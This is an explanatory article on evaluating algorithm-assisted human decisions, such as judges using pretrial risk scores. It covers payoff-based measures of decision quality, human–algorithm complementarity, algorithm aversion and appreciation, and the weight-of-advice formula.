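# Algorithm-in-the-loop decision making: how laboratory and real-world evaluations of human–algorithm decisions differ

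## What algorithm-in-the-loop decisions are and why testing the algorithm is not enough

An algorithm-in-the-loop decision is one that a person makes after seeing an algorithm's output. Judges read risk scores before they rule on release or sentence, and some doctors see a suggested diagnosis next to the scan. Child protection agencies give social workers predictions about the families they screen. The person who decides is called the decision-maker, and the defendant, patient or child is called the decision subject. To test whether such advice improves decisions, researchers have run about three times as many trials on constructed exercises as in working institutions, and the two settings often produce different results.

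### From the case file to the outcome

Pretrial release clearly illustrates the parts of an algorithm-in-the-loop decision. At a first-appearance hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides on what terms an arrested person may go free until the case ends. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how judges there received a risk score. Employees of the clerk's office searched online records and calculated the defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a point system used in many American courts. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA from about 750,000 past cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool.

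The PSA uses nine facts, listed in APPR's *How the PSA Works*: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six items about earlier convictions, missed court dates and sentences to incarceration. It does not use race or gender. Each fact carries points, and different facts count towards different outcomes. Suppose the defendant is 22, has an old conviction and missed a hearing last year. The conviction and the missed hearing raise the score for failure to appear. Age does not affect that score, but it does count towards the score for a new arrest. The clerk gets these two scores, each from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

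A risk score is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, expressed as a probability or, as with the PSA, a rank. In the places where researchers built and tested the PSA, a score of 1 on each scale corresponded to a success rate of about 90 percent, but APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a court adopting the tool cannot know its own rate until it has collected results. The score does not include a recommendation, meaning an action that the system proposes, so local officials have to write a table that matches scores to conditions of release. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, for instance, the two scores together place a defendant at one of five risk levels, and the violence flag moves the defendant up one level.

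Writing the table is a policy decision. APPR points out that a person with no criminal record who faces a serious violent charge will score very low, and many jurisdictions add guidance to treat that person more strictly than the scores alone would warrant. The same scores can therefore lead to different recommendations in two counties.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the formula's recommendations in Dane County. The formula recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", under which the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing. The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, and may follow, alter or disregard the recommendation. The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes hears from the defence about the defendant's job and family,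 neither of which goes into the score. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

The judge's decision only partly determines the outcome. Some defendants pay the bail and leave, while some who get a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held. Those who are released may miss a hearing or be arrested again, though a new arrest does not necessarily mean a new crime. In the first 1,891 cases that Imai and colleagues analysed, the judge chose a signature bond about three-quarters of the time, and slightly under 30 percent of the defendants missed a court date.

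### The algorithm-in-the-loop framework

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, proposed the term "algorithm-in-the-loop" for arrangements in which an algorithm informs a person's decision. The term reverses "human-in-the-loop", which they use for computer systems that rely on human labour to overcome their own weaknesses. For example, people label photographs or correct errors, and the model improves. At a bail hearing, the algorithm instead helps a person with tasks people do badly, such as finding patterns in large datasets. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, concluded that the main outcome to evaluate is therefore the human's decision.

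*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) draws nearly the same distinction, and its examples suggest a way to test for it, which is to ask what would remain if the algorithm were removed. A physician prescribing steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury would still treat patients without the software that warns about diabetes. But if a video recommender that accepts corrections from people lost its algorithm, there would be no recommendations to correct. Natarajan and colleagues argue that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are really like the physician's, and that their evaluators focus too much on the model's performance as a result.

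Lawyers use the older term, "human in the loop", more broadly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define it as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", which would cover both the Dane County judge and someone who checks a machine's output before it goes out. When they wrote, more than forty government policies in the United States required some human oversight or involvement of this sort. A rule that requires a human in the loop may therefore create what Green and Chen call algorithm-in-the-loop decision making, so a reader has to check who makes the decision rather than rely on the label.

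In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, published later in 2019, Green and Chen set out three principles for people who make predictions, or decisions based on predictions, with a model's help.

The principle of accuracy asks that people predict better with the algorithm than they would without it. The yardstick is the same person unaided, so a judge could meet this demand and still predict worse than the algorithm does alone. (The participants in Green and Chen's own experiments did just that.)

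The reliability principle is more demanding because it requires decision-makers to be able to tell how well they and the algorithm are each performing, and to adjust their reliance to match. Reliance here means how far a decision follows the algorithm's output, whether or not the output is right, so high reliance is neither good nor bad in itself. The principle matters in practice because people who defend the use of risk scores in court often say that the judge has the final word and can set a mistaken score aside, which assumes that judges can identify the mistaken scores.

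Under the principle of fairness, people should respond to the algorithm in the same way whatever the race or gender of the person they are assessing. If a judge takes a high score seriously when the defendant is black but dismisses it when the defendant is white, the decisions will be biased even if the scores are not. Green and Chen call such patterns "disparate interactions".

They offer the three principles as a starting point and acknowledge that just procedures must also be consistent and open to correction. Under the first principle, the goal is better prediction, which a sentencing judge might well dispute.

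### Why the model's accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a model on past cases and report how often it was right. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, observe that these figures describe the algorithm alone, not what would happen if a person used it as an aid. Notation from *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), helps explain the difference. *X* is the recorded facts, *U* is relevant information that only the judge can see, such as remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The algorithm's prediction is *f*(*X*), and the judge's own prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). The decision, *D*, may draw on both predictions and on aims that are not predictions, such as retribution. A validation study compares *f*(*X*) with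 what defendants later did, so it contains no information about *g* or about how the judge uses the two predictions to reach *D*.

An invented example shows how much the accuracy of the final decisions can vary while the algorithm's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that in 100 cases the algorithm would be right in 80 and the judge, unaided, in 70. They agree in 70 cases and are right in 60 of those. They disagree in the other 30, where the algorithm is right in 20 and the judge in 10. If the judge defers to the algorithm in exactly the 20 disagreements where it is right, 90 of the final decisions are correct. This is better than either could do alone, a result that researchers call complementarity. If the judge defers in all 30 disagreements, 80 decisions are correct. If the judge defers only in the 10 disagreements where the algorithm is wrong, 60 are correct.

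Wang and Baiocchi call a decision "yielding" if it matches the recommendation only when the decision-maker sees it, and "contrarian" if it matches only when the decision-maker does not. All other decisions are the same with or without the display, so they cannot contribute to its effect. A high agreement rate can therefore include many decisions that would have matched the recommendation even if it had been hidden. In Dane County, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 75 percent of cases where they saw it and about 70 percent of cases where they did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the recommendation did not change the rate of mistaken decisions.

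Decision-makers can ignore an algorithm's advice. Kentucky required risk assessments in all pretrial release decisions from 2011, and the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90 percent of defendants. As Green and Chen recount, the actual rate rose slowly to 35 percent and then fell back towards its original level. One reason people discount algorithms is algorithm aversion, the tendency to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. Hospital staff who see too many warnings may also start to ignore them, which medical researchers call alert fatigue.

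The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than it deserves. Psychologists divide it into errors of omission, where people fail to notice that the system has gone wrong, and errors of commission, where they follow it without considering evidence against it. In the evidence from courts so far, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find many overrides by judges and little sign of over-reliance, so legal writers, who worry a good deal about automation bias, may be worrying about the wrong thing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi want longer studies before the question is considered settled.

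A decision-maker may also read the score and believe it, but have a goal other than predicting risk accurately. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in felony sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, so the judges were not ignoring the tool. Yet they were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts in its review of field research, and public safety did not improve as the tool's designers had expected. Someone who thinks youth lessens blame will not regard those lenient sentences as errors, though some will look like errors if reoffending is the only measure.

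### What the laboratory removes and what the field hides

To measure how algorithmic advice affects decisions, researchers need to compare decisions made with it to similar decisions made without it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who sees the algorithm's output, or in which cases, so they can attribute a difference in results larger than chance would produce to showing the output. Wang and Baiocchi collected 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, of which 206 were laboratory or vignette studies and 68 took place in the field. A laboratory experiment here means one that uses constructed tasks with no consequences for any decision subject, and it may run in a web browser. A field study examines real decisions in a working institution, using either its records or a trial.

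Participants in laboratory studies are often crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies of reliance, reports that 20 used crowd workers or other lay people, and that about a third simulated the AI system instead of using a real one. Researchers also choose tasks partly for convenience. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, attributes the popularity of predicting reoffending to readily available public datasets, and notes that few studies examined hiring, where data were scarce.

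External validity is the extent to which findings from such studies hold for other people, tasks, settings and outcomes. Many writers speak of "ecological validity" instead, and usually mean that an experiment resembles the real world. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* that the term no longer has a fixed meaning. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it in a much narrower sense, for the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing in the environment that it indicates. Urie Bronfenbrenner later used it to ask whether participants experience a study's setting as the investigator supposes they do, which can be true in a laboratory. Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to the "real world". For a bail experiment, a claim specific enough to check might be that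 the findings hold for sitting judges who use the algorithm for months at first-appearance hearings, where they have a police affidavit and hear lawyers argue.

Laboratory experiments give researchers control. They can show the same defendant to hundreds of people, with and without the score, and ask each for a probability. By choosing past defendants who were released, they also know how every case turned out. But the experiments leave out the institution in which real decisions are made. No one goes to jail, no lawyer objects, and participants leave after about twenty minutes without learning how the tool tends to behave. The experiments also leave out professional pride. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. In their 2020 summary, Green and Chen wrote that experiments on Mechanical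 Turk are "no substitute for in situ evaluations", though useful for spotting problems that might arise in practice.

A field study examines decisions in a real institution, but it often lacks the data needed to explain them. Court records show that a judge set bail, but not what risk the judge had in mind or how much the decision depended on risk at all. The outcome that would test the judge's view is also often missing, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date (the problem of selective labels). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An effect that small could arise because judges ignored the scores, deferred to them in the wrong cases about as often as in the right ones, or had goals the scores do not measure. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and court records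 alone seldom show which one is correct.

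## Deciding what counts as a better decision

To show that a tool improved decisions, an evaluator first has to say what makes one decision better than another. Settling this before collecting data is safest, since afterwards it is tempting to pick the measure on which the tool did well.

### Writing down the decision problem

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) takes its definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory and information economics. The evaluator writes down an uncertain state (the relevant fact that nobody knows yet), the actions open to the decision-maker, the information they will see, and a payoff for each combination of action and state.

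Consider a worker on a child protection hotline who must decide whether to send an investigator to a family. The uncertain state is whether the child will come to harm if nobody steps in. The worker can investigate or close the call. The information is the caller's account, the family's records and a risk score. For the payoffs, suppose that missing a harmed child costs 10 and a needless investigation costs 1 (the numbers are invented):

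| | Child would come to harm | Child would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 0 | −1 |
| Close the call | −10 | 0 |

The evaluator also needs to know the probability that information *v* and state *θ* occur together, which Hullman and colleagues write as *π*(*v*, *θ*). A rational agent who knows *π* can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is, given the information on the screen: *q*(*θ*) = *π*(*v*, *θ*) / Σ *π*(*v*, *θ*′), where the sum runs over all possible states *θ*′. The agent then takes the action with the highest average payoff under *q*. Hullman and colleagues call this the normative decision and measure people's decisions against it.

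The standard for judging a decision is the best use of the information available when it was made, whatever happens afterwards. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain may have decided well even if the day stays dry. If researchers count every bad outcome as a mistake, even someone who reasons perfectly will seem to make many mistakes.

### A closer prediction can lead to a worse decision

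With these payoffs, investigating can be the better decision even when the child is unlikely to come to harm. If the risk of harm is *r*, the expected loss is 10*r* from closing the call and 1 − *r* from investigating. Investigating is better when 10*r* > 1 − *r*, or when *r* is above 1/11 (about 9 percent). In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless action divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act when action was needed. A worker who follows this rule will often be right to investigate families where nothing would have happened.

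Suppose a child's true risk is 10 percent. One worker estimates 8 percent and another estimates 20 percent. The first estimate is much closer, but it falls below the threshold, so the first worker closes the call. The second worker correctly investigates. A study that scored only the accuracy of predictions would wrongly rank the first worker higher.

The first worker's mistake is small, however, because closing the call has an average loss of 1.0, against 0.9 for investigating. If the true risk were 60 percent, closing the call would have an average loss of 6.0, against 0.4 for investigating. Counting wrong actions treats these two mistakes alike, so it is better to add up the payoff lost. A better prediction can also leave the decision unchanged. If a tool moves the worker's estimate for the child whose true risk is 60 percent from 20 percent to 55 percent, the worker investigates either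 way.

Researchers can also treat a prediction as a decision, with the stated probability as the action. The payoff must then be a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a participant loses money in proportion to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Someone who believes the risk is 10 percent would do best to answer zero. If the loss is proportional to the square of the gap instead, the best answer is 10 percent.

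If people report their probability estimates honestly, an evaluator can later compare those estimates with any decision threshold, including one that nobody had proposed when the study ran. The comparison shows what a person should do given their estimate, but real decision-makers may do something else. For example, the Virginia judges who were lenient with young, high-scoring defendants may have predicted reoffending accurately.

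### When a loss counts as bias

Researchers often conclude that people relied on an algorithm too much or too little. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if participants had the information a rational agent would need to find the normative decision.

They illustrate the point with an imaginary study of flight bookings, simplified here. Suppose researchers tell participants that a model correctly classifies 80 percent of late flights and 80 percent of punctual ones, and that it predicts a delay for this flight. If one flight in ten runs late, the chance of a delay is only about 31 percent, because false alarms about punctual flights outnumber correct warnings. If half of all flights run late, the chance is 80 percent. When both kinds of error are equally bad, a rational participant should book in the first case and not in the second. If researchers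 never tell participants how often flights run late, they cannot call either choice a mistake.

If participants have this information, researchers can start to investigate the source of a loss. People may begin with the wrong base rate, misread the display, revise their beliefs incorrectly, or choose badly given what they believe. It is also always possible that they misunderstood the instructions. Related methods separate out the loss due to misplaced reliance.

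Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions against this standard. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer that researchers could in principle score, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best response (3 of them only in some experimental conditions), while 25 did not and 4 reported too little to tell. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants.

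The studies that fell short include well-known work on attitudes to algorithms, such as a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore, which reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment on risk scores did give participants enough information, but scored their answers by one rule and paid them by another.

The audit shows that most of the experiments could not establish their papers' conclusions about bias, but it does not determine whether those conclusions are true. The count of 10 may be too high, because Hullman and colleagues accepted a flat fee as a clear payoff rule even though a flat fee pays the same for every answer. The two coders also divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones together, so a second full reading might reclassify a few.

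In the blog post *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, Jessica Hullman argues that researchers should give participants a goal in decision experiments. People have their own goals outside the laboratory, she says, but leave them behind when they take part in a study. If the researcher does not supply a goal, each participant will make one up, and nobody can tell a bad answer from a good answer to a different question. Hullman is responding to researchers, such as those who study how people use public health dashboards, who object that real decisions rarely come with agreed payoffs. They question inventing a payoff for an experiment when no single payoff governs a decision such as whether to wear a mask.

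A commenter who studies how people estimate probabilities offered the counter-example of asking people to rank CVs for a job. The exercise might teach us something about hiring even though there is no known correct ranking to reward. Hullman replied that watching recruiters fill a real vacancy would be sound descriptive research, but that the laboratory version removes the goal of hiring someone good, which makes the rankings impossible to interpret.

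The same commenter gave a stronger example, in which he had asked people for the probabilities of related events, such as Britain leaving the European Union, Greece leaving, both leaving and either leaving. He then checked whether their answers were consistent with probability theory, which doesn't require payoffs. Hullman's rule seems right for claims that people decided badly, but researchers can study some kinds of rationality without it.

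In a field study, evaluators can't expect a judge to adopt their table of payoffs. They can still choose one, state whose values it represents, and report how decisions score on it with and without the algorithm. The result may show that the algorithm made decisions better or worse by that standard, but not that a judge with other aims reasoned badly.

### Person alone, algorithm alone, or both

Once there is a payoff, the evaluator can compare three ways of deciding. Each pair answers a different practical question.

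| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Person with algorithm against person alone | Should the office show its staff the algorithm's output? |
| Person with algorithm against algorithm alone | Does the person improve on what the algorithm would decide? |
| Person alone against algorithm alone | If only one of them can decide, which should it be? |

Complementarity requires passing the tests in both the first and second rows, and a tool can pass the first without passing the second. Suppose a judge decides 70 out of 100 cases correctly alone and 75 with an algorithm's help, while the algorithm alone decides 80 correctly. The court would get more correct decisions by showing the judge the algorithm's output, but it would get even more by using the algorithm alone.

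This pattern is common in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The other results, more than nine-tenths of the total, could not show whether there was complementarity. The studies that measured the AI alone may also differ from the rest in other ways.

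That analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it doesn't cover risk scores such as the PSA. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 review by the same researchers, is a better guide to risk scores because it covered mostly older kinds of AI. It found that people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat that benchmark where people alone were better than the AI, and to fall below it where the AI alone was better.

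Complementarity requires the person and the algorithm to have different strengths. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a proof by Donahue and colleagues that, in their model, complementarity is impossible if one side is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Before paying for a large trial, an evaluator can therefore look for types of case where the person does better than the algorithm. If there are none, the best the tool's designers can reasonably hope for is that the person learns to defer to it.

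*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that extra information from an algorithm does no harm to an ideal decision-maker who knows how the algorithm's output, their own information and the truth are related. The benefit shrinks as the algorithm's information overlaps more with the person's own.

That proof takes the person's own information as given, but real workers choose how much to find out. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision-maker who receives advice and then decides whether to spend time or effort gathering more information. In some conditions, the advice makes decisions worse even though the decision-maker is fully rational. A hotline worker who sees a low score might skip a phone call to the child's school, which would save time but miss a few more children at risk. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the payoff includes staff time,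 so the evaluator also has to settle this in advance.

Some places forbid leaving such decisions to an algorithm alone. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* requires a judicial officer or other responsible person to make all decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and bars any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". A field trial there could not use a score alone to decide whether to release or detain someone.

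It may still be possible to compare the judge with the formula alone by using case records. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate the formula's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it. Where the judge and the formula agreed, neither could do better. Where the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, the records show how that person behaved. The records don't show how defendants would have behaved where the judge set cash bail and the formula would have released them without it. These made up about 9 percent of cases when the judge decided alone, and about 7 percent when the judge saw the recommendation. An analyst can find the worst and best possible results for the formula alone by assuming first that all these defendants would have misbehaved, and then that none would. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a refined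 version of this method and found that the formula would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did.

In some settings, a comparison with the algorithm alone means little. A risk score leads to a decision only through a local table that turns scores into actions, and a different table might reverse the result. The comparison also makes little sense where the person's work includes interviewing a family or examining a patient, because without that work there would be no decision of the same kind to compare.

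### What the risk score leaves out

The table in the hotline example gives a payoff of zero for investigating a child who would otherwise come to harm, which assumes that an investigation always prevents the harm. Real investigations sometimes fail, and the risk score does not show where they are likely to succeed.

Suppose an office has one free investigator and must choose between two families. A visit would reduce the risk to the first family's child from 40 percent to 38 percent, and the risk to the second family's child from 15 percent to 5 percent. The first child is at higher risk, but visiting the second prevents five times as much harm. An evaluator who looked only at risk would think a worker who chose the second family had ignored the score, and would record an error.

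Courts face the same difficulty. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a scheme by Imai and colleagues that calls a case "preventable" if the defendant would misbehave only if released, "risky" if the defendant would misbehave whatever the judge decided, and "safe" if the defendant would not misbehave either way. A perfect predictor of behaviour after release would rate preventable and risky defendants equally high, although a stricter decision would change the behaviour only of the preventable ones. Nobody can observe the same defendant both released and held, so sorting cases this way requires stronger assumptions than measuring risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues left it out of their analysis for that reason.

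*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) uses data from five randomised trials to compare choosing people by risk with choosing them by expected benefit. The trials covered cash grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied a great deal among people with the same risk. Choosing people by expected benefit did substantially better than choosing them by risk, even for a policymaker who gave extra weight to those worst off.

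Sharma and Wilder got this result, however, by giving their model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate very accurate estimates of benefit. The data from most of the trials were not good enough to make such estimates. An office that ranks families by risk may therefore be doing the best it can with its data. It may also have a moral reason to rank them this way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that helping those at highest risk can match common ideas about who deserves help.

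Fairness requires more than one payoff table, because a needless investigation that takes the office a few hours may do the family far more harm. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) gives the decision-maker and the decision subject separate payoffs and works out which trade-offs between them are attainable. Evaluations should also report results by group. In Dane County, the formula's excess of needless bail was particularly large for non-white defendants, which an overall average would have hidden.

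Payoff tables based only on the decision and the outcome cannot account for procedure. Two defendants who get bail and return to court have the same payoff, even if only one had a proper hearing. An evaluator who cares about procedure has to measure it separately, for example by recording whether defendants could see their score and correct mistakes in it.

### When officials disagree about the payoffs

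Officials do not have to agree on the payoffs before an evaluation starts. Suppose a trial finds that, per 1,000 calls, a tool leads workers to miss 5 fewer harmed children and open 40 more needless investigations. The tool is worthwhile for anyone who thinks missing a harmed child is more than 8 times as bad as a needless investigation. An official who puts the ratio at 10 should favour the tool and one who puts it at 5 should oppose it, though both can accept the trial's findings. If every official's ratio is above 8, they should all favour the tool, even if they disagree on the exact ratio.

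Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from Dane County to compare the decisions of an unaided judge with those of the formula. They varied how much needless bail counted relative to a wrongful release, from 0.01 to 100 times as much. For missed court dates, the results favoured the judge once this ratio was at least 1.63. By the threshold rule, someone with that ratio would set bail only when the chance of a missed hearing was above about 62 percent. For violent crime the ratio was 0.35, which corresponds to a threshold of about 26 percent. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and they did not favour the formula at any ratio in the range.

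They also analysed missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests separately. This is sensible when officials disagree about which outcome matters, because a combined score would hide the disputed weights. The evaluator should still name the outcomes and the range of ratios in advance.

Another approach is to ask the public. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, so detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime. They concluded that no existing risk assessment tool can identify such people. If harms are weighed this way, a trial that compared judges with and without a score could find an improvement and still miss the better policy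 of detaining nobody based on the score. An evaluator can easily check for this by adding a simple fixed rule, such as releasing everyone, to the comparison.

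## Measuring how people combine advice with their own judgement

Comparing payoffs shows whether a tool improved decisions, but not how people used its advice. Green and Chen ran online experiments in which participants predicted the behaviour of defendants and borrowers, and asked them how they had used the algorithm's risk score. Participants described five strategies.

Some people followed the score in most or all cases. One wrote, "i mostly trusted the algorithm to be more objective than i was."

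Others started from the score and adjusted it to fit the person described. This strategy can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already seen. Someone who starts at the algorithm's 60 percent may come down only to 50, while someone with the same facts who starts at their own estimate of 30 percent may go up only to 40.

A third strategy was to consult the score only when unsure. People who do this use the algorithm more or less depending on their own confidence, which is a poor guide if confident people predict no better than others.

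Some participants made their own judgement first and then adjusted it towards the score. When the advice comes from another person, people usually adjust too little. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites studies in which people moved 30 to 35 percent of the way towards the advice, although moving halfway would generally have been more accurate. Psychologists call this advice discounting and attribute it to egocentrism and overconfidence.

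The last strategy was to ignore the score. "I don't think the algorithm can be relied on", one participant wrote.

These are people's own accounts, given after 40 predictions, and may not match what they did. Most research therefore measures behaviour.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies on why people reject algorithms that predict better than they do. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how past business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, to make 15 predictions themselves and see the results, to do both, or to do neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions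 or their own for ten more students.

Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, although its predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own only $1.38. Seeing the model perform made participants less likely to bet on it in all four studies that varied what they saw. In two of these, participants ranked American states by airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better.

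People seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among participants who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In one airline study, newcomers to the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right.

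People's confidence in their own predictions also affected whether they chose the model. In the second study, some participants earned a bonus for predicting within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. The easier target raised their confidence in their own predictions but not in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model.

The effect has limits. In Dietvorst and colleagues' larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among them, 55 percent of those who had seen the model perform still bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

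Logg and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. (It was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so both labels were roughly true.) Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30 percent when it was attributed to people. The gap was similar when they predicted the chart positions of songs (37 and 21 percent) and whether two strangers would like each other (38 and 26 percent). Asked to predict the result of the experiment about strangers, 119 researchers expected on average that people would prefer human advice.

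The two sets of experiments are compatible because they tested different comparisons. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other people, and their participants never saw it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly made participants choose between an algorithm and themselves. Even then, as Logg and colleagues point out, those who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than not. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. These professionals used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

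Later work has looked for the conditions behind each result. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) is a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Its co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need a personal approach. In the experiments reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, aversion disappeared as the AI's past error shrank or the human's grew. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion (0.21 standard deviations), which they think is often a product of how researchers study it.

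If Lu is right, judges are likely to be averse to algorithmic advice, because few of them believe that a statistical tool predicts better than they do, and many would say that a defendant deserves individual attention. Experiments in which lay people guess weights from photographs therefore give little reason to expect judges to welcome a risk score.

### The influence formula

To measure how far advice moves an estimate, researchers divide the distance the person moved by the distance they could have moved:

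influence = (final estimate − own estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − own estimate)

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court, sees an algorithm's estimate of 60 percent, and settles on 45 percent. The influence is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the judge did not move, and 1 means the judge adopted the algorithm's estimate. Psychologists call the same quantity "weight of advice" or "weight on advice". (The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the 2026 review of reliance studies, prints the fraction upside down, which would give 2 here.)

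The formula can give extreme values when the person's and the algorithm's estimates are close. If the person's own estimate is 58 percent and the algorithm's is 60, a final answer of 64 gives an influence of 3, and a final answer of 50 gives −4. If the estimates are equal, the formula divides by zero. Green and Chen left out cases where the two differed by less than 5 percentage points. This is sensible, but it removes cases where the algorithm confirms what the person already thought, which can still affect a decision by making the person more confident in it.

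The final estimate can also fall outside the range between the person's first estimate and the advice. With a first estimate of 30 and advice of 60, a final estimate of 75 gives an influence of 1.5, and a final estimate of 20 gives about −0.33. Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of recording values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0. This keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the average, but some of those answers may be good ones. Suppose 30 percent of all defendants miss court. A judge estimates one defendant's risk at 50 percent, and the algorithm, using separate evidence, estimates it at 60 percent. Because both sets of evidence indicate above-average risk, combining them with Bayes' rule gives about 78 percent. The influence is then 2.8, which the usual practice would record as 1. This argument becomes weaker the more the judge and the algorithm rely on the same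 facts.

Very different strategies can produce the same average influence. If half the participants copy the algorithm and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway towards its advice. In the photograph experiment, the influence of the "algorithm" had a standard deviation of 0.37. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so many participants must have been close to 0 or 1. Evaluators should report the whole distribution. They should also report influence separately for groups of decision subjects, since it can differ by the defendant's race.

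How much influence is best depends on how accurate the person and the algorithm are. If the person's errors and the algorithm's errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight on the algorithm that gives the smallest average squared error is

*w* = *σ*²(own) / (*σ*²(own) + *σ*²(algorithm))

where *σ* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of each one's errors. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the person is typically off by 20 pounds and the algorithm by 10, it is 400/500, or 0.8. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so participants who moved 45 percent of the way towards 163 moved too little. Had the advice been 220 pounds, the same 45 percent would have been too much for most of them.

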